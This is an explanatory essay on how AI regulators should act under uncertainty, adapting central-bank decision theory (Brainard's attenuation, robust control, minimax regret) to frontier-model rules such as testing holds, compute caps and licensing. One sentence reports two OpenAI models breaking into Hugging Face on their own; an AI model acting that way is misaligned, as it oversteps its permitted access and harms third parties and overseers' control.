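# Cautious or Aggressive Regulation of AI Under Uncertainty

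## What is an AI regulator uncertain about?

AI regulation consists of the laws, executive orders and official standards with which governments try to limit the harm from artificial intelligence while keeping its benefits. Its newest branch covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and replace them within months. Regulators must make decisions before they know how dangerous the models are or what effect a new rule will have. Central banks face the same problem when they set interest rates, and economists have studied it since the 1960s. They found that some kinds of uncertainty are a reason to do less than a fully informed policymaker would, and others are a reason to do more.

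A regulator can do too little and allow harm that a stricter rule would have prevented, or do too much and give up real benefits to guard against a danger that was small or that the rule didn't reduce. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so quickly that an early response may lock in useless policies, while a late one may leave society exposed.

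In the spring of 2026 the White House faced the dilemma when deciding how long federal agencies should have access to a powerful new model before its developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft executive order from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The order that President Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30. The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the arrangement voluntary and limits it to models with advanced capabilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence.

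The government's time with a model could be too short or too long. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) noted in its summary of the order that models of this kind can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. An agency with too few days will therefore miss flaws that attackers go on to use. On the other side, Newsday (2026) reported that Trump had put off an earlier signing out of concern that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. A long hold also harms safety, because the trusted partners get early access partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, and they must wait until the government's time is over. The published order doesn't estimate any of these harms.

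### Two meanings of "cautious"

Two advisers can both recommend caution and want opposite things, because one wants the regulator to act cautiously and the other wants the industry to. Of the three numbers, a central banker might well call 14 the cautious one, and an environmental lawyer might choose 90. In monetary policy, a cautious bank changes its interest rate only a little. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, a survey for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, remarks that economists came to treat gradualism and caution as the same thing. Writers on AI tend to use the word differently. Gibson and Tang, in a Harvard Kennedy School paper on how to assess AI rules, think it reasonable that policymakers "err on the side of caution", by which they mean that the rules should follow the precautionary principle.

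From here on, a *small step* is a response weaker than the one the regulator would choose if it knew everything, and a *forceful step* is a response stronger than that. For example, a 90-day hold is a small step if a fully informed regulator would choose 120 days, whatever the current rules are.

*Attenuation* means taking a small step because the regulator is unsure what its response will do. *Gradualism* means taking a series of small steps and checking the results between them. Barlevy, like many economists, uses "gradualism" for both, but a regulator can attenuate once and never move again. *Precaution* means restricting an activity, by any amount, before anyone has shown its harm. Even a 14-day hold is precautionary if it applies to a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

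### The gap, the instrument and the loss

In the standard economic set-up, which Barlevy lays out, a policymaker wants to keep some quantity at a target. Outside forces push it away, and the policymaker adjusts something it controls to push it back. The Federal Reserve, for example, might adjust a short-term interest rate to keep inflation at 2 percent.

An AI regulator's *instrument* is whatever it can adjust, such as the length of a hold, a testing duty or a limit on computing power. The *gap* is the difference between the level of risk the regulator sees and the level it aims for. That target will seldom be zero, because eliminating all risk would mean giving up the technology. A sensible target is the level below which further reductions would do more harm than good, so a regulator can miss it by allowing too much risk or too little.

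A *loss function* measures how bad it is to miss a target by a given amount. The usual choice is to square the miss, so that missing by two units is four times as bad as missing by one. Suppose one policy is certain to miss by two units, for a loss of 4. Another has an even chance of hitting the target exactly or missing by four, for a loss of 0 or 16. Both policies miss by two units on average, but the *expected loss*, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities, is 4 for the first and 8 for the second. Squaring therefore penalizes unpredictability, and much of the economics of policy under uncertainty follows from this.

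Squaring also treats a miss above the target and an equal miss below it as equally bad. That simplification is tolerable for inflation near 2 percent but harder to accept for AI, since a month's delay to a product is not as bad as a successful attack on a power grid. A regulator who believes one kind of error is worse can write the difference into the loss function, where others can see it and dispute it.

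### Five unknowns

A regulator that knows what it wants may still be uncertain about five things: the current state of risk, the effect of its rule, how persistent the problem is, the trade-off between safety and benefit, and which model of the whole situation is right. It is a mistake to group these together as "uncertainty about AI", as people often do, because they can call for opposite responses. Uncertainty about a rule's effect is the classic reason to take a smaller step, as the economist William Brainard showed in 1967, while uncertainty about persistence can be a reason to take a larger one.

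A regulator can be uncertain even about the present state of risk, which sounds like the easiest of the five to find out. It may not know about a danger that has already led to an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, on their own, broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the European Union's AI law, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao [高], 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

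Central banks have a version of this problem that better reporting cannot fix. They set policy partly by the "natural" rate of unemployment, the rate the economy would settle at in normal times, which nobody can observe. In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, a speech given as chair of the Federal Reserve, Powell (2018) recalled that many estimates of that rate had fallen by about a percentage point, equivalent to some 1.6 million jobs, since the bank began withdrawing its crisis-era support. An AI regulator can likewise be wrong about both the current level of risk and the level it ought to accept.

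A regulator is also uncertain about what effect a rule would have. How much danger a 30-day hold removes depends on how many flaws the agencies find in that time, how many of those flaws software makers then repair, and how many developers volunteer. The hold could even raise the risk if it keeps the best tools from defenders while attackers use a rival model that is nearly as good. In Barlevy's analysis, a policymaker who doubts both the size and the direction of an effect is in a much worse position than one who doubts only its size.

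*Persistence* is how much of a disturbance carries over into the next period. At a persistence of 0.5, half of a problem is left after one period and an eighth after three. At 0.9, nearly three quarters is left after three. Above 1, the problem grows by itself. A chatbot fault that its maker can repair overnight has low persistence. A dangerous model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download has a persistence close to 1, because a regulator can't recall the copies. If models help to build more capable successors, this year's risk could lead to a larger one next year. Singer and colleagues expect serious incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as capabilities improve, but no one can put a number on the persistence of AI risk.

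A regulator is also uncertain how much protection and other useful work the country gives up for each unit of misuse a restriction prevents. The same skill that lets a model find a hole in a hospital's software for an attacker could let the hospital find it first. Accordingly, the June order has federal agencies screen models with strong cyber abilities and also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models where appropriate. A regulator could know exactly how much misuse a restriction stops and still have no idea what the lost uses were worth. Central banks face a similar problem when they bring down inflation, because they can only guess how much output will be lost.

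The uncertainty discussed so far is mostly what economists call *parameter uncertainty*, where the regulator trusts its account of how AI causes harm but is missing some of the numbers. Under *model uncertainty*, the regulator does not know which account is right. Someone who thinks of an AI model as a product with hidden defects will want tests before release. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, instead sees a system that keeps adapting, among people whose behaviour is just as hard to foresee, so nobody could have looked for some of the harms beforehand. Singer and colleagues raise the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research. Danger could then build up inside a company before it releases anything, and a pre-release hold would come too late. Testing more products more carefully does little to show a regulator which of these accounts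 is right.

### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921, the American economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of a further distinction, between risk and uncertainty. With *risk*, the odds are known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record, as with house fires. With *uncertainty* in Knight's sense, nobody has a sound basis for stating the odds.

AI regulators face both risks that can be measured and risks that can't. Researchers can sample a widely used chatbot's answers and count how often it gives the wrong dose for a common drug. They can't do the same for the chance that some future model will slip permanently out of its developers' control, because there is no series of past cases to count. AI-driven cyberattacks fall in between, because they have a record, but it is short and much of it concerns models that newer ones have already replaced.

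This matters because a regulator cannot minimise expected loss without probabilities. One reply, which Barlevy attributes to the economist Christopher Sims, is that a policymaker can always form a subjective best guess and calculate with that. Barlevy is not persuaded that everyone should have to. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, people choose between two lotteries with identical prizes, one with a known chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. Ellsberg expected most people to prefer the known chance, and experimenters from 1964 onwards found that they do. These findings don't settle whether a public authority should act on the same preference, and Barlevy concludes that no criterion is inherently the correct one when probabilities are missing.

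The dispute has reached AI policy, where people who agree about the uncertainty draw opposite conclusions. Howell argues that some harm is inevitable because regulators cannot foresee the outcomes, so governments should concentrate on redress, for instance through insurance. Gibson and Tang also think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails under this uncertainty, but they favour precaution, combined with rules that the regulator can later expand, revise or abandon.

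Much of the disagreement depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Gibson and Tang are concerned with "near-existential" harm, and redress is of little use if the harm is too large for anyone to compensate. Howell's proposal is also difficult because an insurer needs some estimate of the odds to set a premium, and Howell holds that this estimate is missing. Insurance looks better suited to moderate harms that recur often enough to be counted.

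### Why central banking is the best-studied case

Central banks repeatedly make the same kind of decision with a known instrument, and they record their reasons. Decades later, economists can compare what the policymakers believed with what better data show. Powell's speech makes this comparison for the 1960s, 1970s and 1990s. It also describes the Federal Reserve's task as avoiding two errors: moving too fast and cutting an expansion short, or moving too slowly and letting the economy overheat. Powell compared Brainard's advice to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine of unknown strength. He then named situations, such as a looming financial crisis, in which a central bank should do "whatever it takes".

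The comparison with AI has limits. A central bank can reverse a rate rise at its next meeting, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute, and nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. AI risk also has no official index like the one for inflation. The economists' reasoning about what to do under each kind of ignorance can still apply to AI, but their estimates of how far to move an interest rate cannot.

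### Who regulates advanced AI at the end of 2026

The European Union has the broadest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has enforced the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Makers of the most advanced models must address dangers that include cyberattack and loss of human control, while rules for certain high-risk uses of AI do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028 (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit is small, with 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24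 (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

In the United States, the binding laws written specifically for frontier models are state laws. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's survey of the three, describes their common core as transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law took effect in January 2026 and Illinois's starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will register developers and oversee incident reporting, and that the Attorney General has set up an AI unit to enforce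 the law.

The federal government relies on cooperation. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", but the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Later that month, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An order signed the same day replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so recent American documents may use either term.

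Britain has no general AI statute. Existing regulators apply their own rules to AI in fields such as medicine and finance. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models in cooperation with their developers, but it has no legal power to stop a release.

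## When does doubt about a rule's effect call for a smaller step?

Doubt about a rule's effect calls for a smaller step when strengthening the rule also makes its outcome harder to predict. If one unit of a testing duty might remove one unit of risk or three, then two units might remove two or six, which doubles the gap between the good and bad results. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) found that the best policy under this kind of doubt differs significantly from the best policy under certainty.

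### Brainard's derivation

Barlevy writes the model in one line:

y = x − (k + e)r + u

For an AI regulator, x is the gap it sees before acting, r is the strength of its rule, and y is the gap that remains afterwards. Each unit of the rule closes the gap by k on average, and the error e is the amount by which the true effect differs from k. The term u covers everything else that moves the risk after the regulator acts, such as a new criminal group or a sudden advance by a foreign developer. Both e and u average zero. The variance of e, meaning its average squared size, is s², so s is roughly the size of a typical error. For now, assume that e and u are unrelated.

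The loss is y squared. The average of any squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so the expected loss has a part for missing the target on average and a part for unpredictability. The average of y is x − kr. Its variance is s²r² plus the variance of u, here called v. Therefore:

expected loss = (x − kr)² + s²r² + v

Strengthening the rule shrinks the first term until r reaches x/k, which is the full response, the one the regulator would choose if it knew that the effect was k. But it also increases the second term all the way. The best compromise is where the slope of the expected loss is zero:

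−2k(x − kr) + 2s²r = 0

Solving for r gives Brainard's result:

r = kx/(k² + s²) = x/(k + s²/k)

If s is zero, this is the full response. Otherwise, the denominator is larger and the response is smaller. Even slight doubt calls for a slightly smaller response. The average miss is zero at the full response, so weakening the rule a little adds only a small average miss, and the square of that miss is negligible compared with the reduction in variance.

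The size of the reduction depends on s/k, the coefficient of variation. Batini, Martin and Salmon (1999), in the Bank of England article *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, use it to summarise how much unpredictability a policymaker must accept for each bit of progress towards the target. The best response is 1/(1 + (s/k)²) of the full one. That is 99 percent when s is a tenth of k, 80 percent when s is half of k, 50 percent when they are equal, and 20 percent when s is twice k. Moderate doubt is therefore a weak reason for holding back, and no finite amount of doubt reduces the response to zero.

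Central bankers have drawn the same conclusion from larger models. In *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, Williams (2013), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, studied the American economy during a large and lasting fall in demand. He found that uncertainty made the best policy more muted and the recovery slower, but that the policy response was still strong.

### A worked example

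Suppose an AI regulator sees a gap of 10. Each unit of its rule removes 2 units of risk on average, with s equal to 1. The simplest such rule is equally likely to remove 1 or 3 units of risk per unit.

The full response of 5 removes either 5 or 15 units of risk, leaving 5 units of excess risk or 5 units of excess restriction. The loss is 25 in both cases. Brainard's formula gives a response of 20/5, or 4, which removes either 4 or 12 units, leaving 6 units of excess risk or 2 units of excess restriction. The losses are 36 and 4, for an average of 20.

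| Strength of rule (r) | Average gap left | Square of average gap | Variance due to the rule | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | −2 | 4 | 36 | 40 |

These losses leave out v, which would add the same amount to every row. Doing nothing is the worst choice in the table. Even a regulator that overshoots to 6 loses less than half as much.

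In this example, attenuation reduces the risk of overregulation, but the regulator must accept more AI risk. If the rule turns out to be weak, a response of 4 leaves more danger than a response of 5 would have, so the smaller step does not protect the public against the worst case. It does better on average only because it avoids so much needless restriction if the rule turns out to be strong.

A regulator can also try to reduce its doubt. Brainard pointed out that a change in the system alters how effective policy is by changing how predictable the system's response is, as well as its expected size. In the example, halving s to 0.5 raises the best response to about 4.7 and cuts the expected loss from 20 to about 5.9. Doubling the rule's average effect to 4 while leaving s at 1 cuts the loss by the same amount. So a regulator may gain as much from a trial or an audit that shows how well its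 testing duty works as from a duty twice as powerful.

### Why general unpredictability changes nothing

The variance of u only adds a constant, v, to the expected loss, whatever r the regulator chooses. If v is 30, the expected loss is 55 for the full response and 50 for the smaller one, so the regulator still chooses 4.

A policymaker whose only uncertainty is about outside disturbances should act as if its best forecast were sure to come true. Economists call this *certainty equivalence*, and Batini and colleagues trace it to work by the economist Henri Theil in the 1950s. The result is easy to overlook, and Barlevy complains that people sometimes cite Brainard as if his advice covered every kind of uncertainty.

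In Brainard's model, governments have no reason to regulate AI lightly just because nobody can foresee what it will do, although this is a common argument. Unforeseeable breakthroughs and attacks belong in u, which covers influences on the outcome other than the rule. To use Brainard's result against a strong rule, a critic has to show that the rule's own effect is in doubt and that the doubt is large compared with the effect.

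### When the rule's effect and the danger move together

The derivation assumed that e and u were unrelated. Brainard did not think this would always hold. In *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019) recall his warning that a correlation between them can call for doing more rather than less.

Let c be the covariance of e and u, a number that is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The variance of y then includes an extra term, −2cr, and the best response becomes:

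r = (kx + c)/(k² + s²)

In the example, a covariance of 5 raises the best response back to 5, the full amount. A covariance of 10 raises it to 6, more than the full amount, and a covariance of −10 lowers it to 2.

A positive covariance means that the rule works unusually well when the danger is unusually high. Pre-release testing may have one, since examiners tend to find more flaws in a model that has more of them. A strong testing duty would then remove the most risk in the most dangerous years. A voluntary hold could have a negative covariance. If developers drop out when competition becomes fierce, and the same competition leads them to release dangerous models, the hold is weakest when the risk is highest. The formula implies relying less on such a hold, though replacing it might be better.

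Sometimes the same unknown number determines both how large the danger is and how much a rule reduces it. Suppose developers are using 5 units more computing power than the regulator would like, and each unit adds either 1 or 3 units of risk, with equal probability. The gap is 5 or 15, which is 10 on average, and each unit of a cap on computing power removes 2 units of risk on average, with s equal to 1. These numbers match the earlier example, but the best response here is 5. A cap that removes all 5 excess units closes the gap whichever figure is right, whereas a cap that removes 4 leaves 1 or 3 units of risk. The regulator therefore has reason to choose a weaker cap if it is unsure how well the cap will hold, but not if it is unsure only how dangerous computing power is.

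### Several modest rules instead of one large one

A policymaker that knows exactly what its instruments do needs only one of them to reach one target. Brainard found that a policymaker uncertain about their effects should generally use all of them, even for a single target. This works for the same reason that investors spread money over several shares, which is that independent errors partly cancel out.

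Suppose that the AI regulator has two rules, each with an average effect of 2 and an s of 1, and that their errors are independent. If it sets both at strength r, the expected loss, again without v, is:

(10 − 4r)² + 2r²

The loss is smallest when r is 20/9, or about 2.2. It is then about 11, compared with 20 for the best single rule. Each rule is only slightly more than half as strong as the single rule, but their combined strength is greater, at about 4.4, and the average gap is only 1.1. A third rule of the same kind would reduce the loss to 7.7 and a fourth to 5.9. The benefit of adding rules therefore shrinks quickly, and each new rule also adds paperwork, which is not included in the model.

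The benefit also depends on the errors being independent. If both rules always fail together, they do no better than one, and the loss stays at 20. For example, one dishonest developer can defeat both a testing duty and an incident-reporting duty if both rely on the developer to describe its own model honestly. Pairing a duty on developers with something that works without their help, such as money for hospitals to repair their software, would come closer to the independence that Brainard's result requires.

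Williams's advice seems to conflict with this. A central bank with several instruments should rely on the one whose effect is least uncertain, and turn to the others only once that one is exhausted. The difference comes mostly from how unequal the instruments are. In Brainard's model, with independent errors, the regulator should use each rule in proportion to k/s². Two rules with the same average effect therefore get equal use if they are equally uncertain. If one has half the s of the other, it gets four times the use, and if its effect is known exactly, the regulator should use only that rule. Central banks have long experience with interest rates and much less with substitutes such as large bond purchases, so a strict order of preference makes sense for them. An AI regulator has no instrument with a comparable record, which is a reason to spread its effort across several.

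### How strongly AI rules work

Central banks estimate k and s from long records. One British study that Batini and colleagues describe used 17 years of data on inflation, output, the exchange rate and interest rates. There is much less evidence on the most widely discussed AI instruments.

Licensing would require a developer to obtain a permit before training or releasing a model. Neither the June order nor the three state frontier laws require one, so the United States has no record of refused permits to show what refusals achieve. The effect of licensing would depend on how often examiners recognised a dangerous model and how many developers moved abroad to avoid licensing, neither of which is known in advance.

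A cap on computing power would limit the calculation used to train a model, and there is at least one estimate relevant to its effect. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, a developer held to a fixed amount of computing power for two years could by then train a model that would have needed 3 to 28 times as much at the start. That is a wide range for the central number in a proposed law. The estimate also comes from tests of how well models predict text, so using it to estimate a reduction in danger adds more uncertainty.

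Export controls have the longest record of the three. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek had trained the underlying system on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the 2022 limits. Critics took this as a sign that the controls did not work. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, which suggests that the controls did hold it back. Estimating k would require knowing what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted. Slowing a Chinese company also does not necessarily reduce the risk from AI, which depends on what that company and its rivals do next.

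For all three instruments, s may well be as large as k, in which case Brainard's formula would recommend about half the full response from any one of them used alone. That is a guess, and for some rules even the direction of the effect is in doubt, which is a harder problem. The formula is more useful for showing what a regulator should find out. To justify a strong cap or a strict licence, a government needs evidence about the size of the rule's effect, which further proof that AI is dangerous will not provide.

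### Blinder's defence and the gap left open

Brainard's result became popular among central bankers only in the 1990s. Dupraz and colleagues give much of the credit to Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, who turned the result into a plain recommendation to do less. In a 1998 book, he advised central bankers to estimate how far to move, move less than that, watch what happens, and then either continue or change course. Blinder knew that the mathematics supports this advice only under certain conditions, but he thought it wiser in practice than the mathematics could prove, and he considered "a little stodginess" at a central bank entirely appropriate.

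Batini and colleagues report a study in which the economist Brian Sack compared American interest rates with the best policy according to a statistical model. When he ignored doubt about the effects of policy, the best policy involved larger moves than the Federal Reserve had made. When he allowed for that doubt, the recommended moves became somewhat smaller. The Federal Reserve's caution is consistent with Blinder's account, although a central bank might also move slowly for other reasons, such as a dislike of reversing itself in public.

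Blinder's recommendation depends on the regulator being able to revise its rule later. In the worked example, a regulator that starts with 4 units and finds that a gap of 6 remains can conclude that its rule is weak, provided nothing else has changed, and strengthen it. Central banks regularly get the chance to make such revisions, and so would an AI agency that can adjust a testing duty on its own, but legislatures seldom do. Blinder's argument is therefore much stronger support for a small first step by an agency that can adjust it than for a weak statute.

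A more basic objection is that attenuation deliberately leaves part of the gap open. The regulator in the example chooses a step that it expects to leave 2 of the original 10 units of excess risk. Dupraz and colleagues observe that the central bank, likewise, does not expect inflation to reach its target and considers the shortfall worth accepting. They add that the policy can be self-defeating if the public anticipates the shortfall. In the financial press, BasisPoint Insight's *Hasn’t Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* (2026) also raises doubts about Brainard's advice, citing a concern in modern theory that too much caution may be the greater danger.

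For AI, the objection is strongest where the people who bear the remaining risk are not the ones who benefit from the lighter rule. A hospital's patients gain little from a developer's earlier release date if attackers use the model to shut the hospital down. Brainard's squared loss doesn't account for this, because it weights both kinds of error equally. Suppose instead that the regulator gives three times the weight to squared misses that leave too much risk. If the rule is equally likely to remove 1 or 3 units of risk per unit of strength, a response of 4 now has an expected loss of 56, while the full response of 5 has the lowest possible expected loss, 50. A smaller step is then no longer justified, and at any weight above three the regulator should go beyond 5.

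## What if the regulator cannot put probabilities on the outcomes?

A regulator without data on how strongly its rule works would have to make up the numbers to use Brainard's formula. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls exact predictions on weak foundations "incredible certitude" and says analysts make them because the public rewards simple analyses that end in a clear recommendation. Some economists think a regulator in this position should choose its policy without probabilities.

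### Preparing for the worst case

In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the *minimax* rule for people who don't know the odds. Under this rule, they choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, illustrates planning for the worst case with a puzzle by the mathematician Richard Bellman. A hiker walks one mile straight into a dense forest from a long, straight road, takes a nap, and wakes up not knowing which way the road lies. Walking a mile in any direction and then circling the napping spot at that distance will reach the road within about 7.3 miles. The path with the shortest worst case takes at most about 6.4 miles, and the hiker can choose it without knowing how likely each direction is.

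Engineers use the same idea, which they call *robust control*, to design systems that still work when their model of the machine is slightly wrong. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into the study of economic policy. *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) describes a policymaker who roughly trusts one model and considers a set of others near it. To find a policy's weak points, the policymaker chooses as if a "perverse nature" will pick the most harmful model in the set.

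The hiker knows that the road is exactly one mile away, and this fixes the list of possibilities. A policymaker has to choose which models to include, and that choice can determine the answer.

### Brainard's problem with a range instead of odds

Barlevy applied minimax to Brainard's own model. Suppose again that an AI regulator sees a gap of 10 and that its best guess is that each unit of its rule removes 2 units of risk, so that the full response is 5. This time it knows only that the true effect lies between a low value a and a high value b, both above zero. If the rule is as weak as possible, a gap of x − ar remains. If it is as strong as possible, it overshoots by br − x. Strengthening the rule shrinks one miss and enlarges the other, so the worst case is least bad when they are equal:

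x − ar = br − x

r = 2x/(a + b)

The robust response is therefore the gap divided by the midpoint of the range.

| Possible effect of each unit | Robust response | Its worst loss | Worst loss of the full response (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 to 4 | 4 | 36 | 100 |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 6.7 | 44 | 56 |

The regulator takes a small step when the rule's effect could be anywhere from 1 to 4, because it mainly worries that the rule will be much stronger than expected. If the range is 0.5 to 2.5, it takes a forceful step, because its main worry is that the rule will hardly work. Several early papers on robust control found that uncertain policymakers should respond more forcefully. Barlevy shows that this finding came from the particular models in those papers, although some readers took it for a general result.

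If the effect could be anywhere from 1 to 3, the robust response is 5, whereas Brainard's formula gave 4 when effects of 1 and 3 were equally likely.

For a real AI rule, the regulator would have to ask whether its best guess of the rule's effect is more likely to be far too high or far too low. A testing duty might be nearly useless if examiners miss almost every serious flaw, but if they already expect to find most of them, it can't be many times better than expected. That is a reason to make the duty stricter. A ban on a whole type of model could easily restrict far more than the regulator intended, which is a reason to make it narrower.

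### Rules that might backfire

If the rule might increase risk, the robust response is to do nothing. That leaves a gap of 10 and a loss of 100. Any amount of the rule would make the loss larger if it did increase risk, so inaction has the best worst case.

The switch to inaction is sudden. Suppose the effect could be as high as 4. If the lowest possible effect changes from 0.01 to −0.01, the robust response drops from 4.99 to 0. Switching to 0 reduces the regulator's worst possible loss from 101 to 100, but if the best guess of 2 is correct, it raises the actual loss from almost nothing to 100. Barlevy remarks that some people may think a minor consideration is dictating the decision here.

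By contrast, a regulator that uses probabilities can respond to even a substantial chance of backfiring by using less of a rule rather than abandoning it. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that each unit of the rule removes 3 units of risk and a one-in-four chance that it adds 1. The average effect is still 2, and Brainard's formula gives a response of about 2.9, for an expected loss of 43 instead of 100.

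Many AI rules could backfire. Strict licensing might lead developers to train their models in a country with weaker oversight, where the first regulator cannot inspect them. A cap on computing power might push researchers to find training methods that need less of it, which any group could copy. Since nobody can rule out such effects, a regulator that applied minimax literally would adopt neither rule, however dangerous AI seemed.

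A weakness of the argument for inaction is that it assumes the rule can backfire when the danger is greatest. Suppose that in a safe world the gap is only 2 and each unit of a licence adds 1 unit of risk, because developers leave to escape what they see as pointless paperwork. In a dangerous world the gap is 10 and each unit removes 2, because other frightened governments adopt the same licence and developers cannot avoid it by moving. The minimax response is now about 2.7, with a worst loss of about 22. A regulator therefore needs to ask both whether a rule could backfire and in which circumstances.

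The regulator can also design the rule so that there is less doubt about whether it will help or harm. The EU applies its AI Act to models that companies place on the European market, wherever they trained them, so a developer gains little by moving its computers abroad. It could still leave the European market.

### Three criteria and one table of losses

Suppose a regulator must choose between light rules, staged rules that let developers build stronger models only after passing tests, and a temporary halt. The regulator doesn't know whether it is in a safe world or a dangerous one. The losses below are invented.

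| Policy | Loss in safe world | Loss in dangerous world | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Staged rules | 10 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Halt | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

A regulator using minimax picks the halt, because its worst loss is only 30.

The statistician Leonard Savage thought minimax too pessimistic and in 1951 described an alternative, *minimax regret*. The regret of a policy is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for the same world. In the dangerous world, staged rules have a loss of 40 and the best policy, the halt, has a loss of 20, so the regret of staged rules is 20. A regulator using minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is staged rules, which are never more than 20 worse than the best policy.

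If the regulator can assign a probability p to the dangerous world, the expected losses are 100p for light rules, 10 + 30p for staged rules and 30 − 10p for the halt. Light rules are best if p is below 1/7, staged rules if it is between 1/7 and 1/2, and the halt if it is above 1/2. Three sensible regulators with the same facts could therefore choose three different policies because they estimate p differently.

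Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, prefers minimax regret because it leads to a policy reasonably close to the best one in every possible world. Minimax can also make evidence useless. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies choices between an existing treatment and a new one when even unlimited data would not fully reveal which is better, and finds that a minimax decision-maker keeps the existing treatment whatever the data show. An AI agency that reasoned this way might keep its existing policy, whether a ban or a free market, no matter how many trials favored changing it.

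Minimax regret also gives a reason to diversify. Manski shows that a planner using this rule to choose between two treatments for many similar patients, without knowing which is better, will give each treatment to some of the patients. If losses in the table were proportional to the share of cases under each policy, placing three quarters of cases under staged rules and one quarter under a halt would reduce the largest regret from 20 to 15. A health regulator could do this by allowing an AI diagnostic tool in some hospitals and not in others. Diversifying would not work for a danger that a single model could cause, since halting a quarter of the developers does little good if one of the others builds that model.

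But under minimax regret, an option that the regulator rejects can still change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose someone proposes a permanent ban, with a loss of 60 in the safe world and 0 in the dangerous one. The lowest possible loss in the dangerous world falls from 20 to 0, so the largest regret for staged rules rises to 40, while for the halt it stays at 30. The regulator therefore switches from staged rules to the halt. This is a worry in politics, because an advocate could change the outcome just by getting an extreme option onto the list. Expected loss and minimax don't have this problem.

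### The objections to worst-case reasoning

The robust response depends entirely on the ends of the range, which may be the regulator's least reliable guesses. With effects from 1 to 4, the response is 4. If an industry lobbyist persuades the regulator that an effect of 9 is conceivable, the response falls to 2, even if nobody thinks 9 is likely. Svensson (2000), in *Robust Control Made Simple*, finds the same weakness in a model of inflation. The worst model lies on the edge of the set the policymaker assumes, so highly unlikely models can dominate the choice.

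Barlevy replies that a policymaker without probabilities has no basis for calling any model unlikely. This is logically correct, but few regulators know so little. A regulator that can call an effect of 9 far-fetched already knows something about the odds and should use that knowledge.

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed how to choose consistently using a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Their decision-maker judges each option by its highest expected loss across that range. Suppose the regulator thinks the chance of a dangerous world is between 5 and 30 percent. The highest expected loss is then 30 for light rules, 29.5 for the halt and 19 for staged rules, so the regulator picks staged rules. *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) connects this theory to robust control by treating the models close to the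 trusted one as the range of beliefs.

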